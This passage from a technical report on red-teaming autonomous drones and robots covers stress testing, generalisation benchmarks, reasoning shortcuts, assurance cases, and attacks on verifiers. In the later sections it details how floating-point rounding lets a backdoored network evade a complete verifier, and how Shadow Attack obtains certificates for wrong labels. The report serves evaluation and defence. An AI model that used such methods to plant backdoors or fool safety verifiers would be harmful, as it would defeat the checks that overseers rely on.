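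Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that likelihood matters because a tester can nearly always force some failure. For example, no car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Suppose a single gust with a probability of one in a million would push the drone 3 metres too close to the zone, and three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 20, would together push it 1 metre too close. Ordinary falsification selects the single gust because its score is lower, whereas adaptive stress testing selects the three moderate gusts because they are more likely, with a combined probability of 1 in 8,000 if they are independent.

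Lee and colleagues, some of whom worked at the laboratory that later became ANSR's red team, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They searched for the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to nearly collide. They also developed a version that searches for scenarios in which one system fails and another does not. A red team could use it to compare a detector before and after retraining, to check whether the developers had removed a fault or only shifted it to other scenarios.

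The results depend on the model of disturbances. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, but real gusts cluster, so the method may underestimate the likelihood of long gusty periods. A human attacker does not follow a probability model, and may deliberately choose an arrangement of parked vans that would be very unlikely in ordinary traffic. For attacks, the red team should therefore replace likelihood with a measure of the resources the attacker would need.

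None of these methods can prove that no failures exist. Estimating a failure rate from such a search takes further steps, which a later section explains.

### Scenarios written as programs

A search needs an exact description of what may vary. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of detail for driving scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. "A car pulls out while the drone is following another" is a functional scenario. A concrete scenario fixes every position, speed and time so that a simulator can run it.

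Scenic is a programming language for generating concrete scenarios from a general description. A Scenic program specifies the objects in a scene, how they relate, and a range or probability distribution for everything left open. A red team could write a program that puts the red car on any driveway, turned up to 10 degrees from straight, with a van 2 to 4 metres to its left, and that rejects scenes in which a tree hides the car completely. Each sample of the program is a different scene that obeys these rules. HAMERITT's developers planned to use Scenic to vary ANSR's scenarios.

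Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic to test a car running Baidu's open-source Apollo driving software. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops in the road and then walks on. The Scenic program fixes both starting positions and varies when the pedestrian sets off (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). Each run's score was the closest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, minus 2.5 metres, and a negative score violated the requirement. The researchers ran 1,294 random samples in a detailed simulation of a real test track, and 2% of them were violations. These did not follow a simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

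### From the simulator to the track

Fremont and colleagues then ran track tests with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. They selected two scenarios that had failed in simulation (F), three that had passed but were close to failures (M), and two that had passed with only other passes nearby (S).

| Scenario | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
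|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Scenarios that failed in simulation failed again in five of eight track runs, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Scenarios that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs. Simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took another 10 to 15 minutes, so randomly chosen tests would have found few failures in a day.

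The exception was a near miss in scenario M3, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. In simulation, the closest distance in M3 was 5.85 metres, more than in the supposedly safer S1. M3 was considered risky because similar scenarios had failed. A red team that picks track tests by score alone would have overlooked it.

The eight runs cover only two failing scenarios, and the researchers left out another group of simulated failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. Five in eight is therefore a weak estimate of how often simulated failures recur on the track. Repeated runs of one scenario, F1, produced both a collision and a pass at more than 6 metres, so a single successful track run would not have shown that the car was safe in that scenario.

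To examine the gap, the researchers measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each run again five times. Even then, the real and simulated paths differed at the worst moment by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that counts errors in both position and timing. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. The repeated simulations also differed from each other, though less, because Apollo or its link to the simulator did not behave identically each time.

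The score was also flawed because it used the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The collision scored 2.06 metres, while a near-collision in F2 scored 1.58. A car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian in front of the bumper is farther from its centre than one beside the door. For the drone, the red team should measure distance from the rotor tips.

### Predicting failures without a simulator

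Building an accurate simulator for a camera-based robot can take months. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one. They studied two learned controllers for a robot arm that picks up objects, each of which succeeded about 65% of the time in familiar conditions. They used an image-editing model to alter pictures from the robot's cameras, for example by adding a person or changing the light, and then measured how far each edited picture lay from the training pictures in the controller's internal representation.

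The method sets the anomaly threshold so that 35% of ordinary pictures exceed it, matching the 35% failure rate. If 90% of the pictures with a raised table exceed that threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on the real arm, under 12 changed conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The predicted order of the conditions, from most to least harmful, correlated well with the real order (0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the first controller, the method correctly predicted that a small change in table height would harm performance far more than a person standing nearby. In the trials, the change in height cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

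An error of 19 points is large when the success rates range from about 10% to 65%. Part of the error may come from the real trials, because about 20 per condition give only a rough success rate. The ranking is probably more useful, because it can direct a red team's limited hardware time to the worst conditions. When the researchers collected more training data in the three conditions with the worst predictions for the first controller, its success rate there rose two- to sevenfold.

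The method can predict only failures caused by visible changes, so it would miss the effect of making an object heavier. Editing the lighting left the shadows unchanged, and a new object could have a different shape in each camera's picture. The predictions used only the first picture of each attempt, so they did not track how an error develops. For the search drone, edited pictures could suggest that snow will confuse the detector, but only a closed-loop test would show whether the drone flies lower for a better look or abandons the search.

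### Finding the component at fault

After a mission fails, developers need to know what to repair. Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs of their six unsafe track runs and attributed one to perception, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movements and four to planning. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the planning failures, it typically switched back and forth between giving way and going first.

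Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, warn that without access to the software's internal states, such a diagnosis is "slow at best and impossible at worst". They add that testers must also distinguish coding errors from unsuitable algorithms and bad training data, which need different repairs.

Logs show what each component did, but not whether the mission would have succeeded if that component had done better. To test that, the red team can repeat the failed mission with one component's output replaced by ground truth. HAMERITT's perfect perception does this for the detector. If the drone then succeeds, the detector's errors were necessary for the failure. A planner has no ground truth, so the team must substitute a route from a trusted reference planner, which may be too slow to use in flight.

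This works when there is one fault, but with two it can attribute the failure to both components or to neither. Suppose the drone should pass a keep-out zone at 9 metres, but an error in its estimated position and a planner that cuts corners both bring it closer. The errors are 3 and 2 metres in the first invented case below, and 5 and 6 metres in the second.

| Component replaced | Clearance with small errors (m) | Clearance with large errors (m) |
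|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 (inside the zone) |
| Position estimate | 7 | 3 |
| Planner | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

The requirement is still 5 metres. When the errors are small, replacing either component fixes the failure, so each test seems to identify the only cause. When they are large, neither replacement is enough, and a team that tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither component contributes to the failure. Testing every combination solves the problem in principle, but four components require 16 versions of each mission, and repeated runs of each version if the results vary.

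In a closed loop, the replacement also changes what happens next. A drone with a perfect position estimate takes a different route and sees different cars, so it may avoid the original fault or meet a new one. The team can reduce this problem by restarting from a saved state shortly before the failure. The team must also supply the true data at a realistic range, which the test of NEUSIS's planner probably did not do.

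### Staged checks of drone missions

When a language model writes the drone's mission program, the program is another possible source of failure. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) checks such programs in stages. The first stage examines the code's syntax, its commands to the drone and whether it matches the user's request. Programs that pass then fly a simulated drone, and a language model judges the recorded flight against the mission and a written description of the surroundings. If a program fails, the system sends the diagnosis to the model that wrote the program, and that model tries again.

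Of 293 programs for five types of mission, 151 passed the code checks, but 103 of those failed in the simulator or the flight check. The errors depended on how the program interacted with its surroundings. In a separate experiment without flight checks, delivery programs flew the aircraft straight into a building in eight of ten runs. Every farm survey started from the wrong edge of the field, although the code looked sound.

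The share of requests that ended with an accepted program rose from 34% with a single attempt to 88% with the staged checks and up to 15 attempts. However, the system's own checks decide what counts as a success, and they can be wrong. Experts judged 12 of 15 flights to be bad, and the flight checker accepted three of those 12. Repeated attempts make a wrong acceptance more likely. If the checker accepted each bad flight with an independent probability of 25%, a generator that produced only bad flights would still get one accepted within five attempts 76% of the time. Twelve flights are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but a red team should have people or an independent program judge the accepted missions.

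Astu and colleagues also flew three accepted missions on a small real drone, once each, in an open field and over shortened distances. All three succeeded. They did not fly any rejected programs, so the flights cannot show how many of the simulated failures would have happened on the real drone.

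## Checking claims of generalisation

To check a claim of generalisation, the red team needs scenarios that differ from those the developers used, and it has to say how they differ. A search for failures, by contrast, can use any scenario within the threat model.

### Three meanings of "new"

Suppose the developers trained the search drone with a scenario generator, a program that draws missions at random from chosen settings. The target cars were red or blue, the weather was sunny or rainy, and the streets were straight or curved, but no mission combined a red car, rain and curved streets. A red team could then run three different tests, all of them with "new" missions:

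| Test | Car colour | Weather | Street layout | What success supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New samples from the same generator | Red or blue | Sun or rain | The same streets, with cars parked elsewhere | The drone works on the kind of mission it trained on |
| New combination of familiar factors | Red | Rain | Curved | The drone can handle familiar factors in a combination it has not met |
| Factors absent from development | Green | Snow | Cul-de-sacs | The drone can handle these particular new conditions |

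Tests on new samples give the result that is easiest to interpret. The test missions come from the same distribution as the training missions, so the success rate fairly estimates how the drone would do on further missions from that generator, but it is not evidence about missions the generator cannot produce.

In this example, development covered seven of the eight combinations of colour, weather and layout. The eighth, a red car on a wet, curved street, may still cause errors. The wet bonnet reflects the sky, and the drone sees it from angles that did not occur on straight streets.

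A test using conditions absent from the training data supports a claim only about those conditions. For example, success in snow is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in fog. Snow may not even be new to the detector, because many developers start from a network that somebody else trained on photographs from the web, some of which presumably show snow. The red team should therefore ask what data was used to train every learned component. When the team changes the target car, it also has to change the drone's briefing to match, since a drone briefed to find a red car should fly past a green one.

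### What high scores on LIBERO meant

Researchers can easily mistake the first kind of test for something stronger, as the example of LIBERO shows. They use this set of simulated robot-arm tasks to score vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements. These models are not hybrids, but a hybrid's developers could make the same mistake.

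By 2025 many models succeeded in over 90% of LIBERO trials. Zhou, Xu and colleagues pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks were the same as the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and scenery. Only the objects' starting positions differed, by amounts too small to see.

Zhou and colleagues then tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, while varying the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Success fell to 0% in some conditions, mostly when objects had moved or the task had changed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 at about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with new positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time while the other two scored zero, a difference that the original benchmark had not shown.

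The models handled rewording and changes in appearance better, but Zhou and colleagues concluded that this was because they had largely memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements as before.

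*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing ten models against changes in seven factors: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. Changing the viewpoint cut the success rate of one model, UniVLA, from 95.2% to 4.3%. Models with a second camera on the robot's wrist usually lost less. Three of these still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when the researchers blacked out the main camera.

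*APT* (2026) explains that the three benchmarks support different claims. LIBERO tests whether a model can repeat tasks it trained on. LIBERO-Plus never changes the goal of a task, so its reworded instructions test robustness to wording. Some LIBERO-PRO instructions name a different object in the same scene, which tests whether a model can carry out a task it has not practised.

Models have since improved on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. With new starting poses, its model reached 96.2%, compared with 46.2% for the best model in the 2025 tests, but changes of viewpoint and large changes of layout remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. Its model attempted each of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants only once, so the result is weak evidence about any single variant.

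Newer tests also cover faults that do not show up in camera images. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied eleven aspects of the robot's hardware and setup, such as its control rate and the calibration between camera and arm. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged. By the same logic, we should not expect training a drone in simulated snow and fog to help it cope with a chipped rotor.

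### How degradation can look small

A common way to express the loss of performance is

degradation = (baseline score − varied score) / baseline score

NEUSIS has a success rate of 61.8%. A 5% loss by this formula would reduce it to 58.7%, while a loss of five percentage points would reduce it to 56.8%.

Even with an agreed formula, a developer can meet a 5% target in several misleading ways. Fei and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models of 2025, give some examples. The degradation figures below are calculated from the success rates in those tests.

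| What changed | Success rate | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | |
| Background | 92.4% | 4.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 11.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 20.6% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 21.0% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 38.5% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 61.7% |

A developer who varied only the background could claim to meet the target. The size of the change also matters. In LIBERO-Plus, the camera's distance from the scene ranges from 1.01 to 2 times the original, and a test using only 1% shifts would barely test generalisation.

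Some variations seem harmless only because the system doesn't use what changed. Rewording the instructions did fairly little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance, so Fei and colleagues deleted them. On one group of tasks, its success rate barely changed. When they then asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero. Similarly, if the search drone never uses the description of the garage next to the red car, rewording it will not affect the drone. The red team should include some changes that alter the right answer.

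A variation may also make the mission easier. If the new neighbourhood has fewer trees, the drone may find as many cars as before while a human pilot with the same camera finds far more. The formula then gives zero degradation, even though the drone has failed to benefit from the better view. Testing the pilot or a reference program on both sets of missions would reveal this.

A low baseline can also make a loss in performance look smaller. With image noise, the success rate of a model called π0-fast fell from 85.5% to 75.8%, a relative drop of 11.3%, about half that of OpenVLA-OFT. But π0-fast still ended up with the lower success rate because it had started lower. A developer could exploit this by including night flights in the baseline missions to lower the baseline.

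An average score can hide poor performance under one kind of variation. OpenVLA-OFT's scores under seven kinds of variation average 72.9%, almost twice its score with a new starting pose. The average also depends on how many missions of each kind the test includes. Suppose a drone finds the car in 60% of baseline missions, 60% of missions with a different car colour and 20% of missions in snow. If 95 of 100 varied missions change the colour and five add snow, the average is 58%. That is a degradation of 3.3% from the baseline, while the degradation in snow alone is 67%.

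The red team should therefore report the absolute scores for the baseline and for each factor alone, and name the worst group. With few runs per group, one group can score very badly by chance, a problem covered in a later section.

The red team should also test factors in pairs. Suppose fog cuts the drone's success rate from 60% to 48% and curved streets cut it to 54%. If the two effects are independent, the drone keeps 0.8 of its success in fog and 0.9 on curved streets, so it should succeed in 60% × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43% of missions with both. A result of 30% would mean that each factor makes the other's effect worse. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials per condition with OpenVLA-OFT and found that pairs of changes consistently reduced success more than they would if their effects were independent. HAMERITT's ten factors form 45 pairs, which is still feasible to test in a simulator.

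### Right answers from wrong concepts

A hybrid system may do well on new scenarios even though its network has learned the wrong concepts, a problem called a *reasoning shortcut*. This can happen when developers train the network only on final answers. Training then checks whether the network's labels lead to the right action under the system's rules, but not whether the labels are right.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network has swapped the two labels, the car still stops for both. The developers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians because the network labels them as red lights.

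| In the image | Network's label | Car | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Drives (right) | Drives (right) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops (right) | Stops (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops (right) | Drives on (wrong) |
| Both | Both | Stops (right) | Stops (right) |

The car makes no mistakes, and more training images would not expose the swap because the table already covers every case.

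Marconato and colleagues show how to count such shortcuts. They assume that each image has one correct set of labels and that each set of labels leads to one action. In this example, the network has to label an empty road correctly, or the car would stop unnecessarily. It can give each of the other three situations any of the three sets of labels that lead to "stop", so there are 3³ = 27 possibilities, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

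If the developers train the same network on the ambulance's rule too, only four possibilities remain. The network must now recognise when there is a red light but no pedestrian, but it can still confuse "pedestrian only" with "both". If they instead design the network so that each label can depend only on its own object, only the correct possibility remains. Researchers call this design *disentanglement*.

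Marconato and colleagues tested how common shortcuts are by training three kinds of hybrid on two simple tasks, with every possible combination of concepts in the training data. Among the models that solved the tasks almost perfectly, 83% to 100% of those without disentanglement had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those with it.

Disentanglement was not enough when the training data had gaps. In one task, the hybrids had to add two handwritten digits after training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Their F1 scores were 85% to 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits. Combining three further remedies, including labels for some of the digits, raised the digit score above 95% for two hybrids but only to 47% for the third. In a separate small task, training on both sums and products brought all three to at least 98%.

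The researchers also tested a hybrid on real dashcam images, asking it to determine whether a car could drive on, stop or turn. It scored 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the 21 concepts behind them, such as red lights and obstacles. After training with labelled concepts, it scored 60.5% for the concepts but 68.2% for the actions. A red team that looked only at the action scores would therefore prefer the version that was worse at identifying the concepts.

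### Finding and preventing shortcuts

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, which includes a program that counts the possible shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a model. For one rule about three yes-or-no concepts, the program found 24 mappings that fit a complete training set and 192 that fit a single example.

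The suite also measures *concept collapse*, roughly the share of the available labels that a network never uses. In a digit task like the one above, a hybrid called DeepProbLog used only about half of the digits. However, the network that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all its labels, so its collapse is zero. To catch a swap, a red team has to compare the network's labels with the true labels, which a simulator can supply.

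If the developers refuse access to the labels, the red team can keep the images and change the rule. Suppose a drone trained to find red SUVs has swapped the concepts "red" and "SUV". It still finds every red SUV, because the rule requires both concepts. But when the operator asks for any red vehicle, it reports white SUVs.

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the concepts in the training data is the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts. This is easy in a simulator but expensive for real images, so researchers have looked for remedies that need fewer labels. One is to have the network compare each new input with *prototypes*, which are typical labelled examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports very good results with prototypes on rsbench after minimal labelling, though these are the developers' own tests. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable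 Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put rules and constraints into a single matrix through which the network can learn. They found that how developers connect the symbolic knowledge to the network is critical.

Work on detecting reasoning shortcuts has concentrated on the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, as when a stopping rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. A red team can look for such symmetries by reading the rules before it runs any missions. It should not expect a guarantee, because the tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

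### Do hybrids generalise better?

The rsbench experiments include a direct comparison between hybrids and purely neural models. Five models learned to choose driving actions from computer-generated traffic scenes, and the researchers then switched to the ambulance's rules. The results are F1 scores for the actions, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Usual rules | Ambulance rules | Degradation |
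|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (hybrid) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Logic Tensor Networks (hybrid) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 12.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 49.5% |
| Concept bottleneck model (neural, predicts concepts first) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 25.0% |
| Network using CLIP, a large pre-trained image model | 0.90 | 0.81 | 10.0% |

(Bortolotti and colleagues give DeepProbLog's loss as 18%, which is the difference in points.)

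Both hybrids held up better under the new rules than the ordinary network, which had the best score under the usual rules. The ordinary network's results varied a lot between training runs, but the gap between it and Logic Tensor Networks is wide. But the best model under the new rules was the one using CLIP, which has no symbolic part. Broad pre-training may therefore help at least as much as explicit rules.

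The hybrids' advantage did not come from accurate concepts. All five models scored between 0.43 and 0.61 on concepts, and the CLIP model scored lowest, although the method for extracting concepts from purely neural models adds its own errors. The experiment also changed only the rules, so for the search drone it supports a claim about new kinds of briefing more than a claim about snow or an unfamiliar street plan.

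### When developers and evaluators share a simulator

If ANSR's red team drew its missions from the HAMERITT settings that the developers used for training, it would test the systems only on new samples from the same generator.

Such missions can be very close to the training data. If the developers trained on a random 9,000 of the 59,049 combinations calculated earlier (ten factors with three settings each), about 15% of random test missions would exactly match a training mission. About 96% would differ from at least one training mission in only one factor.

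A shared simulator also leaks information in other ways. If it contains only one 3D model of a red SUV, the detector can learn the shape of that model's roof rails. If the generator always parks the target facing the street, the drone may learn to ignore cars that face the house.

LIBERO-Plus shows how much a score can rise when the same generator produces both the training examples and the test. Fei and colleagues used their generator to make more than 20,000 training examples and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. These gains mainly show that the model does well on new samples from that generator, although the researchers describe them as greater robustness to unseen variations. Even after this training, the model scored only 30.3% with new starting poses. *Libra-VLA*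 (2026) handles this better by reporting LIBERO-Plus results separately for models that trained on the LIBERO-Plus training set and models that did not.

A held-out environment, which the developers never see, removes the most direct leaks. The robot benchmark CALVIN works this way. In the version that *PAIR* (2026) uses, models train in environments A, B and C and then attempt 1,000 chains of five tasks in environment D. For the drone, the red team could build a neighbourhood with its own street plan, houses and vehicles. The plans in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* include a denser city, which could serve the same purpose if the evaluator kept it from everyone else until the test.

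A new neighbourhood in the same simulator still uses the same physics, sensor models and shadow rendering. Testing in a second simulator would reduce this overlap, and flights over a real neighbourhood would remove it.

The red team needs a new held-out neighbourhood for each round of testing. Once the developers have seen where the drone failed and retrained it, the old neighbourhood has become part of development, even if nobody gave them the files. Several small neighbourhoods are better than one large one, because a hundred missions in a single suburb show only how the drone performs in that suburb.

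## Testing proofs, run-time monitors and assurance cases

No number of successful missions can show that the drone never enters a keep-out zone, because it might enter one on the next mission. Developers who want to claim "never" therefore need an argument as well as test results. An assurance case sets out this argument so that others can check it. The red team looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

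### A small assurance case

Suppose the developers claim that the drone never enters an active keep-out zone while the wind stays below 8 metres per second. They offer four premises (all figures in this example are invented):

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Planner: every route, when planned, stays at least 12 metres from every active zone | A mathematical proof |
| Position: the drone's estimate of its position is never more than 4 metres wrong | Flight logs, and a verified neural network that corrects the GPS position by recognising landmarks |
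| Monitor: if the estimated distance to a zone falls below 9 metres, the drone brakes and hovers, stopping within 4 metres | Braking tests at the top speed of 5 metres per second |
| Tests: the drone has never entered a zone | 2,000 simulated missions |

If a faulty route takes the drone towards a zone, the monitor triggers at an estimated distance of 9 metres. The true distance may be as little as 5 metres. The drone flies 1.5 metres while the monitor reacts and another 2.5 metres while braking, so it stops at least 1 metre outside the zone.

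The red team attacks each premise, and then the step from the premises to the claim:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Effect on the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| At one junction, the planned route crosses a zone | Planner | Survives, because the monitor stops the drone |
| With a tailwind, the drone needs 7 metres to stop | Monitor | Survives while the routes are correct; fails at the faulty junction, where the drone may stop 2 metres inside the zone |
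| A fake GPS signal shifts the position estimate by 15 metres | Position | Fails |
| The simulator gave the drone its true position in every mission | Tests | Loses some support |
| An operator activates a new zone around the drone | The step from the premises to the claim | Fails |

The planner and the monitor use the same position estimate, so they are not independent protections. With the fake signal, a route that appears to pass 12 metres from a zone may run 3 metres inside it. The monitor also calculates 12 metres and doesn't trigger. The simulated missions could not have revealed this because they contained no position errors.

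The last defeater leaves all four premises true. The planner keeps its distance from every zone active when it plans the route, and the monitor triggers correctly when the new zone appears. The drone then hovers inside the zone until somebody intervenes. The developers could fix this with a fallback that flies the drone out of the zone by the shortest route. Fixing the GPS problem requires a second source of position that the attacker can't fake with the same transmitter.

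### What a proof covers

The proof about the planner shows only that a mathematical model meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the drone must do. Suppose the planner represents a route as a list of points, and the developers prove that every point lies at least 12 metres from every zone. If two points are 40 metres apart and a zone 10 metres wide lies halfway between them, each point is 15 metres from the zone's edge. The route satisfies the specification, but the drone flies through the zone. A red team should therefore read the specification before the proof and look for a route that satisfies the specification but breaks the claim.

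Proofs about neural networks usually concern robustness to small changes in an image. The three-pixel detector computes the score 10x₁ − 20x₂ + 5x₃. If an image scores 0.5 and each pixel can change by at most ε, the lowest possible score is 0.5 − 35ε. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.15, so no such change can hide the car. For ε = 0.02 no proof is possible, because the attack described earlier succeeds.

In a network with many layers, the worst case is much harder to calculate. A *complete* verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample, but it may take too long. An *incomplete* verifier calculates cautious bounds, which is faster but may fail to prove a property that holds.

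### How rounding errors defeated verifiers

Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the operations. In the common double-precision format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding the first sum loses the 2020. Cancelling the two 10²⁰ terms first gives 2020.

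Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute claims made by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They attacked ordinary trained networks that classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. First they dimmed an image until the verifier only just declared the network robust for it. They then used the verifier to help find an image, within the allowed changes, for which the right answer won by the smallest margin. Finally, they made random changes of up to two ten-millionths to its pixels until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

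The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images, each tested with five methods of running the networks. It succeeded in half the cases with a fast method that makes larger rounding errors, and in about a fifth with the other four methods.

This attack would be hard to use in practice, because the attacker must control the starting image and make changes far smaller than a camera can record. But it shows that the verifier's "proofs" had exceptions. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better: it proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the dimmed ones, so its cautious bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still get a false proof from it by building a network for that purpose.

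An attacker who supplies the network can do more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network with a neuron that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, so the neuron outputs 1. The solvers inside MIPVerify lost the 1 to rounding and treated the neuron as always off.

The researchers used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel was slightly brighter than black, the network output the next digit, for example a 4 instead of a 3. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the network without the backdoor, when the correct figure was 100%. A weight of 10¹⁷ would make an inspector suspicious, but the researchers could also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights, and the verifier still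 missed nearly all of these switches.

Zombori and colleagues also found a repair for this particular attack. They changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which did not affect the network's accuracy. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify now detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. A certifying authority could therefore approve the altered network and discard the original. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

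More general repairs are difficult. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ε gives no guarantee, because an attacker can design a network that magnifies rounding errors. Exact arithmetic might be too slow, and the drone would have to use it in flight as well. A verifier can instead allow for the largest possible rounding error, but its result then holds only for particular software and hardware. Developers could also restrict the network to coarsely spaced numbers, which can eliminate rounding errors, though researchers had done less work on making such networks robust.

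*TAO* (2025) notes that proofs based on exact numbers can still certify networks that fail in floating-point arithmetic, and that the same network can give different results because processors combine numbers in varying orders. An attacker could therefore design a backdoor that works only on the drone's flight computer. Even a verifier that made no rounding errors would miss the backdoor if it analysed the network in exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a recent example of work on certificates for networks run in floating-point arithmetic.

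A red team should ask which software and processor a proof covers. It can then test the flight computer itself on the images for which the verifier found the smallest margins.

### Certificates for wrong answers

Some classifiers issue a certificate with each answer. In *randomised smoothing*, the software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and reports the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies receive the winning label, the answer cannot change for any disturbance smaller than

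radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In practice the software uses a cautious estimate of p, because it tests only a sample of noisy copies.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made such classifiers issue certificates for wrong labels. Their Shadow Attack smoothly brightens and darkens parts of an image, so it still looks natural to a person. The total change is larger than the certificate covers, and it moves the image so far into the wrong class that most noisy copies also get the wrong label. The classifier labelled one altered picture of black swans as a hook and gave that label a large certified radius.

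On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger average radii than the unaltered ones at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example). On ImageNet, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04), so requiring a minimum radius would have rejected some of them. But the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, and a full search might have found stronger attacks.

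These certificates were mathematically correct, since no small change would have altered the label. But they guarantee only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. Attackers can also use certificates. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses them to guide its search. The attack found smaller adversarial changes than comparable attacks 74% more often, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

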